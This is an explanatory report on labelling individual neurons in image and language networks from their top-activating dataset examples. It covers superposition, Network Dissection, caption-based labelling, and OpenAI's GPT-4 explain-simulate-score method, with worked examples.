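# Inferring what a neuron does from dataset examples, and whether the method scales with data

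## What does it mean to infer a neuron's function from examples?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small computing units called neurons. Training adjusts the network until it does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody assigns a job to any single neuron, so researchers have to work out what a neuron does after training. One common method is to run a large collection of pictures or texts through the trained network, pick out the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they share. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the internal workings of networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call this the simplest way to form a hypothesis about what activates a part of a network.

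### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in a list of numbers *x*, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function σ:

*a* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

The result, *a*, is the neuron's activation for that input. ReLU, the simplest activation function in wide use, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1 has an activation of 4 on the input (3, 1), because 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. On the input (1, 2), the sum is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the activation is 0. The weights act as a template, and the activation measures how well an input matches it. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay the same for every input once training has set them, while activations change with the input.

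In an image network, the first neurons take in pixels and later ones take in the activations of earlier ones. Most such networks are convolutional, so a neuron applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a map with one activation per position. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) calls each element of such a map a neuron, but since all the elements come from the same weights, it is simpler to speak of one neuron with an activation at each position. According to the review *Deep learning for computational biology*, neurons in the second layer tend to respond most strongly to corners and angles, deeper ones to object parts such as noses and eyes, and the deepest ones to whole faces or cars.

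A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. At every token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each block reads and adds to. Within a block, attention moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. The neurons are in the MLP's middle layer. A neuron's input weights determine what in the stream activates it. When its activation is *a*, it adds *a* · *v* to the stream, where *v* is its list of output weights. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so a neuron at the word "security" can respond to "social" just before it. In a model that predicts the next token, the neuron cannot respond to anything that comes after.

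In this report, a neuron in a transformer is a number that comes straight out of an activation function, as in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to single out these numbers rather than, say, the entries of the residual stream. Suppose we apply an invertible linear transformation to a list of numbers and build its inverse into the weights that read the list next. If only linear operations act on the list, as with word embeddings, the model behaves exactly as before even though every entry now means something else, so we have no reason to expect a single entry to mean anything. Making the same change in the middle layer of an MLP would generally alter the model's behavior, because the activation function acts on each number separately. Training therefore somewhat favors aligning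 meaningful properties with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

Many recent language models, including the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, use gated neurons, which have two lists of input weights instead of the textbook neuron's one. A gated neuron computes a weighted sum with each list, passes the first sum (the gate) through an activation function and multiplies the result by the second. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that either sum can be positive or negative, so the activation can have either sign, and interpreting a single neuron means accounting for four combinations of signs, in which it may behave quite differently.

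### From top examples to a label

To infer a neuron's function from examples, a researcher runs a probe dataset through the network, sorts the inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron, and reads the top ones. Suppose the activation peaks on a full stop in all of the top twenty. Full stops are a small fraction of text, so this would be very unlikely if the neuron had nothing to do with them. The researcher concludes that the neuron probably detects full stops and labels it "full stops".

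That label could mean at least three things: that the neuron responds to full stops, that it responds only to full stops, or that the network uses the neuron for something related to full stops. The top examples support these claims to very different degrees.

**The neuron responds to the property.** The examples support this claim best, but they don't establish it. The researcher selected inputs for high activation and found full stops, which doesn't show that full stops in general produce high activation. The neuron might respond only to full stops at the end of a paragraph, or only to those in legal prose. Testing the claim requires inputs selected because they contain full stops, including ones that weren't among the top activations.

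Gurnee and colleagues train simple classifiers to detect a named feature from one or a few neurons, and evaluate them by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really have the feature, and recall is the share of inputs with the feature that get flagged. High precision with low recall may mean that the neuron tracks something narrower than its label, such as French nouns instead of French. Top examples give a rough idea of precision at the very top of the neuron's range, but no information about recall.

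The same examples can also fit several descriptions. If every top example contains a politician's name, the neuron may detect politicians, people, or political content in general, and only well-chosen contrasting examples can distinguish these possibilities. Sharkey and colleagues add that readers bring human expectations to the examples and may recognise a familiar concept where the network has an unfamiliar one.

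**It responds only to the property.** This claim requires that nothing else activate the full-stop neuron, even weakly. The twenty inputs that activate it most strongly cannot establish that, because a second property that activates it half as strongly might never appear among them.

Gerstner and Schütze found that a list of the strongest activations can miss the most readable part of a neuron's behaviour. Their example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights match the word "again". Where both of its weighted sums are positive, which includes its largest positive activations, they saw no obvious pattern. The strongest activation was on the word "door" and the next on the end of "volcanoes". Where both sums are negative, the activation is also positive but much smaller, and there they saw a clear pattern in which "again" was often the correct next word or a plausible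 one, for instance after "once". A tool that kept only the highest and lowest activations would have left those examples out. Gerstner and Schütze picked this one neuron to show what their tool can do, so it doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

**The network uses it for the property.** This claim is about the effect of a neuron's output, but top examples only show which inputs activate the neuron. The full-stop example above comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which describes an automated labelling method. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The top examples would look the same in both cases.

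The neuron might also do nothing important. Räuker and colleagues describe "frivolous" neurons, which can be removed from a network without loss, but such a neuron could still respond perfectly to a property. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that a network need not use a feature just because words describe it well.

An intervention can settle the matter. The usual method is ablation, which sets the neuron's activation to zero or another fixed value and measures what changes. Räuker and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with a supposed dog neuron. If the neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs, ablating it should make the classifier worse at recognising dogs. A drop in performance is fairly good evidence, but the absence of a drop is harder to interpret because the effect of disturbing one neuron depends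 on the context and on which others are disturbed with it. A second dog neuron, for example, could compensate for the loss of the first.

Researchers who call a neuron the neuron for a concept tend to want evidence of both what activates it and how it affects the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that a neuron would correspond to the concept of blue if it met two conditions. Its activation would be large whenever the token is the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing that activation would move the model's output towards or away from things to do with blue. The top-examples method by itself tests only part of the first condition.

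### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

So far, "feature" has loosely meant a property that a neuron might respond to, but the field has no agreed definition. Gurnee and colleagues use the term for an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to use this definition because a network that predicts protein shapes may well rely on a chemical structure no human has noticed yet. They also considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether in one neuron or across many.

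Features and neurons often don't match one to one. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish this from a neuron that responds to several related things. A neuron that activates on knives, forks and spoons is plausibly a cutlery neuron, while one that activates on dice and on poetry is polysemantic. They concede that the line between related and unrelated is subjective for now. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, under which a neuron that responds to two concepts is polysemantic only if intervening on it also affects behaviour connected with both. No list of examples could show that a neuron passes that test, so the rest of this report uses the looser definition, which people can apply by reading examples.

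Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has neurons. People often treat it as another name for polysemanticity, but a layer with just two neurons is enough to pull the two apart. Let the layer represent two features, "dog" with strength *d* and "car" with strength *c*, and let the activations be

first neuron = *d* + *c*
second neuron = *d* − *c*

(The second can be negative, as gated neurons can.) The first neuron rises for both dogs and cars, so its top examples will mix the two, and it is polysemantic. But the features aren't crowded, because the layer has two neurons for two features, which lie at an angle to the neurons. Half the sum of the two activations gives exactly *d*, and half the difference gives exactly *c*. Shi and colleagues make the same point about rotated features in general, so they define superposition by the directions of features in a layer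 rather than by what single neurons respond to.

If we add a third feature, "clock", two numbers cannot in general fix the values of all three, so the features have to interfere with one another. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It can still work if the features rarely occur together, because then a large activation usually has a single cause. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

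Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable because the layer has fewer neurons than features, but polysemantic neurons can also occur without it. Gurnee and colleagues note that a study of one neuron can show that it is polysemantic, whereas superposition is a claim about a whole layer, and demonstrating it conclusively requires identifying more features than the layer has neurons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The difference matters to someone trying to label neurons. If features only lie at an angle to the neuron axes, a suitable change of coordinates would recover them all, but under superposition no such change exists.

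### Three meanings of "scales with data"

Whether this method scales with data is a question that people can mean in at least three ways.

- **The labels get better as the probe dataset grows.** A larger collection contains rarer things, and a neuron that responds to a rare thing cannot get the right label from a collection without it. Räuker and colleagues count the diversity of the dataset among the basic limits of all methods of this kind, which suggests that more of the same text may help little. It is also unclear that more data helps with the claim that a neuron responds *only* to its label. If the researcher still reads twenty examples, a larger dataset just means that the twenty come from further out at the extreme.
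- **The cost depends on the amount of data more than on the number of parameters.** This one is about the bill and has nothing to do with whether the labels are true. More data means more text to run through the network, while a bigger network costs more to run on each token and usually has more neurons to label. OpenAI judged that inspection by people does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, already has 307,200 neurons in the version they labelled.
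- **Networks trained on more data are easier to label.** Here the data in question is the training data, which shapes the neurons themselves. If Elhage and colleagues are right that a sufficiently large network would give each feature its own neuron, one might hope that bigger and better-trained networks turn out cleaner. OpenAI's experience went the other way, with their technique doing poorly on larger models. Larger models differ from small ones in depth and width as well as, often, in how much data they trained on, so a comparison across sizes cannot isolate the effect of the data.

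Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A method could need little compute to run on any amount of text and still produce the same wrong label each time. Labels for one network could also improve steadily as the probe dataset grows, while the next network, trained on ten times as much text, is harder to label from the start.

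## How are a neuron's strongest examples collected and turned into a label?

A program can collect top examples for any number of neurons in one pass through the probe dataset. The network computes all its activations when it processes an input, so the program only has to record the high ones. It is harder to decide which examples to keep and how to show them to the person who writes the label.

### Collecting and marking the examples

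The researcher starts by choosing the probe dataset, and this choice can affect the label. Studies of image networks have mostly used pictures that the network did not see in training, while the best-known collection for language models uses the same kind of text as the training data.

While the inputs pass through the network, the program keeps a list of each neuron's *k* highest activations so far and where in the dataset they occurred. It compares every new activation with the lowest one on the list and replaces the lowest if the new one is higher. If *k* is 3 and the list holds 9.1, 7.4 and 6.0, a new activation of 6.8 replaces 6.0, and one of 5.2 changes nothing. By the end of the dataset the list holds exactly the top *k*, and the program never had to store the rest. With *k* = 20, the lists for the 307,200 neurons of the GPT-2 version that OpenAI labelled would have about 6 million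 entries, whether the dataset had a million tokens or a billion.

Next, the program marks the part of each example where the neuron is active. In an image network, it enlarges the neuron's activation map to the size of the picture and highlights the areas where the values are high. Without such marking, people can easily look at the wrong part of the example. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran the network's operations approximately in reverse to recover the pixels behind each activation. For one neuron, the top nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background, not the objects in front.

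The part of an image that affects a neuron's activation is often much smaller than the area the neuron receives input from. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the difference by covering a small patch at about 5,000 positions in each top image and recording how much the activation changed. In a late layer of a scene-classification network, each neuron received input from a square 195 pixels wide, but the part that affected its activation was about 72 pixels wide on average.

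For text, a viewer typically shades each token by the neuron's activation there. The darkest token is where the neuron activated most strongly, but an earlier token may have caused that activation.

Finally, a person looks at the marked examples and names the pattern. Zhou and colleagues made this a fixed procedure for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw the 60 images that activated a neuron most, cropped to the active region, and named the common theme in their own words. The worker then marked the images that didn't fit and chose a category for the theme, such as colour, texture, object part or scene. As a check, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit an answer.

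Each neuron's precision is the share of images that fit its name, counting only its top 60 images. About 60% of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%.

### Early uses in image networks

In 2009 Dumitru Erhan proposed understanding a neuron through the input that activates it most, and searched for that input by computing an artificial image (Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*). Other researchers also looked at real images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then looked for a neuron that detected faces. Their test set had 37,000 pictures, about a third of them faces.

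"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" takes the 48 pictures with the highest activations as confirmation that the best neuron had learned the concept of a face. It also tests the neuron as a face detector on the whole test set, where the neuron was right 81.7% of the time. Calling every picture a non-face would have been right 64.8% of the time. The neuron was clearly sensitive to faces, but it misclassified nearly a fifth of the pictures despite its convincing top examples.

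In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), Girshick, Donahue and colleagues likewise treated single neurons as if they were object detectors. They ranked about 10 million image regions by a neuron's activation and displayed the top 16. Some neurons had an obvious theme, such as people, text or red blobs. Another responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, an early example of the problem of neurons with more than one theme.

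### Choices that change what the reader sees

The studies above kept anywhere from 9 to 60 top examples for each neuron. A single example is a poor guide because it may be there by accident, and Le and colleagues warn that the most responsive images can reflect noise. With more examples, a reader can see what varies while the activation stays high, such as the colour of the cars that activate a car neuron. But even 60 examples aren't a representative sample. Zhou and colleagues drew their images from a set of about 200,000, so 60 of them are only the top 0.03%. Even a neuron that hardly activates will have a full list of top examples, so it helps to look at the size of the activations too.

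If a neuron responds to the word "whale", one chapter about whales could fill the entire list of strongest examples. The usual solution is to rank each text by its highest activation and include it only once. Girshick and colleagues did something comparable with images by dropping any region that overlapped too much with a higher-ranked one. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) instead ranks images by average activation to label the neurons of image networks. Ranking by maximum favours images where a small spot activates the neuron strongly, while ranking by average favours images where the neuron is active nearly everywhere, so the two methods can give the same neuron different top images.

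Most of a neuron's activation range lies below its top examples. To cover it, a researcher can divide the range into bands and draw a few examples from each. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sort a neuron's activations into several clusters and find a separate label for each, on the grounds that a label for the highest activations alone is incomplete. The drawback is that the reader gets several labels per neuron instead of one.

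Ranking examples from the highest activation down assumes that large positive activations are the interesting ones. ReLU neurons have no negative activations, but gated neurons can, so gated neurons should also have a list of the examples with the most negative activations. Ideally, they would have one list for each combination of signs.

### Network Dissection

Looking at top examples didn't settle the disagreement over whether single neurons are special. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most activated single neurons with the images that scored highest on random weighted combinations of neurons. Both sets looked equally meaningful, which suggested that single neurons weren't special. To test this properly, researchers needed a way to score a label without relying on someone to judge whether the pictures looked coherent.

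Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, provided one. They merged several existing image collections into a dataset called Broden, in which people had outlined and named the contents of each picture, mostly down to the pixel. It covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts and smaller numbers of materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels at once, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method then treats each neuron as an attempt to outline each concept:

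1. Find the activation that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. This is the neuron's threshold.
2. Enlarge the activation map to the size of the picture and mark every pixel that reaches the threshold. The marked pixels are the neuron's mask, *M*.
3. Compare *M* with the mask *L* of pixels that people labelled with a concept, and compute the intersection over union (IoU).
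4. Repeat this for every concept, and give the neuron the label with the highest score, provided that it is above 0.04.

The score for neuron *n* and concept *c* is

IoU(*n*, *c*) = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over all the images with labels of the relevant category. Suppose the neuron's mask has 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 1,200, and they share 400. The union is 1,000 + 1,200 − 400 = 1,800 pixels, so the IoU is 400/1,800, or about 0.22. In the terms of precision and recall, 40% of the neuron's mask lies on the concept and the mask covers a third of the concept. IoU combines the two, and either kind of error lowers it.

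A cutoff of 0.04 is lenient, since two equally large masks reach it by sharing only about 8% of their pixels. But a neuron's mask always covers 0.5% of the pixels, so concepts that cover much more can't score high. If sky covers 5% of the pixels, a neuron whose entire mask lies in the sky scores only 0.5/5 = 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of neurons that get a label but not how networks rank. The score is therefore safer for comparing networks than for deciding whether a particular neuron deserves its label.

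People also judged the labels. For each neuron, they saw 15 images with the active patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. The test covered neurons for which people had already agreed on a good description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden had too few colours and textures to describe what those neurons respond to.

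Bau and colleagues used this score to test random combinations of neurons. They applied a random rotation to the activations of one layer's 256 neurons, which mixes the neurons together without losing information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. So single neurons matched nameable concepts much more often than random directions did, at least in this network and for Broden's concepts. The earlier comparison may have come out differently because people can find a theme in almost any small set of similar pictures.

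The main limitation is the list of concepts. A neuron that responds perfectly to something outside Broden gets a low score or a misleading label, and adding a concept means outlining it by hand in many pictures. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a network that divides pictures into named regions, which gave them 1,825 concepts. They also raised the share of marked positions from 0.5% to 1%. One neuron, in a network trained only to classify scenes, matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. Yet a threshold on its activation told photographs of airplanes from photographs of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so a neuron can evidently detect something fairly well without outlining it well.

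### Logical formulas and captions

A single concept is often too crude a label, even when the list contains the right words. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore allow formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and score each formula by IoU in the same way. Network Dissection had labelled one of their neurons "bullring". A longer formula that included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17, so the neuron apparently detects sports fields in general.

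Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them, which gives about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Trying them all would take too long, so they use beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those. Beam search can miss a good long formula if its beginning scores poorly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a search that always finds the best formula. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to produce the masks, so users can add their own concepts to the list.

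Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some improvement was guaranteed, because a search that also includes longer formulas can only match or beat the best short one on the same data. A person still has to interpret the formulas. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes little sense until someone looks at the pictures and notices the vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

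Captions avoid the fixed list altogether. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a method called MILAN, which writes a phrase for the 15 images that activate a neuron most. To train it, the researchers collected three human descriptions for each of about 20,000 neurons in seven image networks. For a neuron with top examples *E*, MILAN looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

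log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe these examples with *d*. The second term lowers the score of phrases people would use for almost any neuron, and λ, which the researchers set to 0.2, controls the strength of this penalty. Unlike a list of objects, the labels can express relations, such as grass near animals.

MILAN's labels for networks it had not seen in training were closer to human descriptions than those of earlier methods. For one network its similarity score was 0.38, against 0.24 for Network Dissection and 0.01 for logical formulas, which are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they don't read like human descriptions. But the people who wrote the reference descriptions had also seen only the top images, so the score measures how closely MILAN's labels match what a person would write from those images. MILAN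 also made some odd mistakes. It labelled one neuron "noodle dishes" where a person had written about yellow and green animals, food and instruments, and it left cupcakes out of its label for a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes.

Oikarinen and Weng label neurons using CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, rather than relying on human descriptions of neurons. CLIP estimates how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in the probe dataset. The method compares each word's scores with the neuron's activations on the same images and picks the word whose scores are most similar. Labelling all the neurons in five layers of a standard image network took four minutes.

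Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the last layer of a scene classifier, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one of the classes. The method found the exact class name for 58% of the neurons when choosing from Broden's concepts, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. That is encouraging, but neurons in the last layer are probably the easiest to name, since training assigned each of them a single class. In a test of 500 random neurons, they found that the description matched well for about two thirds.

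### Neuroscope and Neuronpedia

The same methods can work on text if someone supplies the concepts. Mu and Andreas also studied a small network that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and they used words and parts of speech as the concepts. Several of its neurons responded when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. Larger language models deal with far more than a list of words can cover, so researchers have mostly gone back to reading top examples for them.

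Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, built Neuroscope, a website with a page for every neuron in a range of small language models. Each page shows the 20 texts that activate the neuron most, each 1,024 tokens long. To find them, Nanda ran each model on up to 9 billion tokens of text that matches its training data. One neuron in a one-layer model activates on "the" after "love", apparently in the comments on arts and crafts blogs. Nanda calls the technique "somewhat unreliable but useful". *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* offers a similar collection for a larger model.

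Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin created, has become the main public site of this kind. It began as a game in which players wrote labels for neurons in GPT-2. According to Neuronpedia's own history, players submitted more than 10,000 labels, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. The site dropped the game in early 2024 to serve researchers more broadly, and in November 2026 it announced data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models. It also covers features that researchers extract from groups of neurons.

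A typical page shows the top examples, how often the neuron or feature activates, and, as a first hint of its effects, which next tokens its output makes more likely. Visitors can also enter their own text and see the activations, which *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* says is useful because top examples can mislead. In one setting for labels written by a language model, Neuronpedia gives the model only 24 tokens around the peak activation, so the model would not see a cause further back in the text.

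### Testing a label by editing the text

Nanda advises treating the first pattern as a guess and then trying to prove it wrong, because a guess can easily be too broad or too narrow. Someone might label a neuron "cutlery" when it responds only to forks. The top examples would all fit the label, and the mistake would show up only in sentences about knives and spoons, where the neuron stays inactive. A label would be too narrow if someone chose "romance novels" for a neuron that responds to fiction in general, because most of the fiction in the dataset happened to be romance. A detective story would reveal this mistake by also activating the neuron. It is best to write down in advance which test inputs should activate the neuron, since almost any result can look reasonable afterwards.

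Small edits to a top example can help show which part of it matters. Nanda suggests deleting words, replacing them with synonyms or opposites, and swapping single tokens for random ones. Gradually cutting text from the beginning shows how much context the neuron depends on. If a neuron activates on "bank" only while "river" is still in the text, "bank" alone is not the right label.

Even careful edits can miss something, as Nanda illustrates with an imaginary Eiffel Tower neuron. The name is split into four tokens, "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". Deleting "Eiffel" or "Tower" switches the neuron off, and deleting everything before the name has no effect, so "Eiffel Tower" looks like the right label. But the neuron might not depend on "el", and only an edit to that token would show this. Changing a letter can also change how the whole word is split, so a researcher who means to change one token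 can end up changing several.

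## How do language models write and score neuron labels?

A person needs a few minutes to label a neuron from its top examples, and GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used another language model, GPT-4, to write and score the labels instead. GPT-4 first acts as the explainer, which reads a neuron's top examples and writes a label. It then acts as the simulator, which sees only the label and some other text, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. Most later methods for labelling the neurons of language models are variations on this procedure.

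### The explain, simulate and score loop

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the explainer's prompt contains five top examples of 64 tokens each. Every token comes with its activation, rescaled from 0 to 10. Most neurons are inactive on most tokens, so the list can be almost all zeros. If a neuron is active on fewer than 20% of tokens, the prompt lists only the tokens where it is active.

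The simulator then predicts the neuron's activations on text the explainer has not seen. For each token, it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities, as Choi, Huang and colleagues explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). If the simulator assigns 70% to 9, 20% to 8 and 10% to 10, the prediction is 8.9.

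The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √( Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*s* − *s̄*)² )

where *ā* and *s̄* are the averages and the sums run over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relation to them. Suppose a neuron has the label "cake", and the test text has five tokens:

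| | He | ate | cake | and | jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulated | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The real activations differ from it by −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0, and the simulated ones by −2, −2, 7, −1 and −2. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 4 + 4 + 42 + 2 + 0 = 52. The squared differences add up to 48 and 62, so the correlation is 52/√(48 × 62), or about 0.95.

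That is a very high score for a simulator that missed "jam". The word "cake" contributes 42 of the 52, and the correlation over the other four tokens is −0.33. A high score therefore mostly means that the label predicts where the neuron's peaks are. The score doesn't depend on the units, because multiplying every prediction by ten or adding three to it leaves the correlation unchanged.

OpenAI also devised a score that takes the neuron's effect on the output into account. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes, call it the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move:

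score = 1 − *D*(simulated) / *D*(average)

Here *D*(simulated) is the size of that movement, and *D*(average) is its size when the neuron's average activation replaces every real one. If the average shifts the probabilities by 0.02 and the simulated activations shift them by 0.005, the score is 0.75. A label that predicts no better than the constant average gets 0. This score takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which they judged a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, because GPT-4 might have been writing labels that helped the simulator in ways people couldn't follow.

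### The scores for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI published a label and a score for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on its top examples. Most of these high-scoring neurons weren't very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to understand many other neurons that were.

The vast majority of labels scored poorly. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151 for OpenAI's labels. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction captures, so 0.15 corresponds to about 2% and 0.8 to 64%. Scores fell towards the later layers of GPT-2 XL and were lower in larger models.

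A good label can get a low score if the simulator uses it badly. A low score may also mean that the neuron has no short description, or that the explainer missed a pattern a person would have found. OpenAI did find that GPT-4's labels were worse than people's. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) argue in their survey of these methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that high scores may reflect the simulator's own skill at matching patterns. They still list ten studies that use this kind of score.

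The published activations, which were used to write and score the labels, also differ slightly from those of the original GPT-2. In August 2023 OpenAI announced, in a notice that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of its activation function. The model behaves almost the same with either version.

### Why the choice of test text matters

Suppose a neuron activates on one token in 10,000. Ten random excerpts of 64 tokens each contain 640 tokens, so the neuron has a 94% chance of staying inactive in all of them. If it does, the correlation is undefined. Testing the label only on top examples avoids this problem but makes it hard to catch a label that is too broad.

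OpenAI calculates its main scores on the pooled tokens of top examples and random excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht report that these scores were more encouraging than those on random text alone. One reason is that random text contains more of a neuron's weak activations. These may be unrelated to the property that dominates the neuron's top examples, in which case a label for that property cannot predict them. The mixed score measures how well a label separates the neuron's strongest behaviour from ordinary text, so it can be high even if the label is useless most of the times the neuron is active.

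Random excerpts are also a weak test of whether a label is too broad, because a handful of them will rarely mention the knives or spoons that would show "cutlery" to be the wrong label for a neuron that responds only to forks.

The mixture also creates a problem, because a simulator can gain a lot just by recognising which excerpts are the top examples. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) reanalysed 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, for which GPT-4's simulations had an average score of 0.160. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top examples first. Without looking at the label, Chen predicted an activation of 1 on every token of those five and 0 everywhere else, and got an average score of 0.227. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it cannot have used the same trick, but the comparison shows how high a simulator can score without finding the right token.

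The labels still carry some information. Chen repeated the simulation with Jev, a newer commercial model, and got an average score of 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 with the labels shuffled among the neurons.

### Counterexamples and other ways to raise the score

Top examples alone give an explainer no evidence about where the neuron is inactive. To supply this evidence, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to its own label, ran them through GPT-2 XL to record the neuron's activations, and had GPT-4 revise the label. The revised labels scored higher. Nanda recommends the same kind of test to human readers. With GPT-4, the test's weakness is that it depends on the model generating the right counterexample.

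More capable explainers also wrote better labels, though the improvement was slow. Training the labelled model with different activation functions raised the scores too, but that doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing model.

The largest gain in scores came from labeling combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. OpenAI started with a random weighted combination of the neurons in a layer and had GPT-4 label it. They then held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the weights so that the combination's activations correlated better with them, and repeated both steps. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting combinations in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that the low scores were due in large part to the neurons themselves. But the procedure adjusts each combination to fit its label, so a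 high score is not evidence that GPT-2 XL uses the combination.

### Transluce's pipeline

Choi and colleagues, who work at the research lab Transluce, applied the loop to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 458,752 neurons. They made it cheap enough to write many labels for each neuron and keep the best. It works as follows:

1. **Collect the top examples.** The probe dataset combines a million chat conversations with web text totalling 10 billion tokens. The neurons are gated, so each gets one list for its most positive activations and another for its most negative.
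2. **Write many labels.** The explainer sees 10 to 20 top examples with the most active tokens marked by double braces. The choice of examples varies from one attempt to the next, which makes the labels more diverse.
3. **Score them.** The simulator predicts activations on 20 top examples from a separate part of the dataset and on 5 random excerpts.
4. **Keep the best label and learn from it.** The winning labels serve as training data for a new explainer, which then writes better labels in fewer attempts.

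One neuron in the last layer shows why writing several labels for a neuron helps. Its top examples are in different languages and on unrelated topics. Four of the five labels that Choi and colleagues display scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The fifth, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

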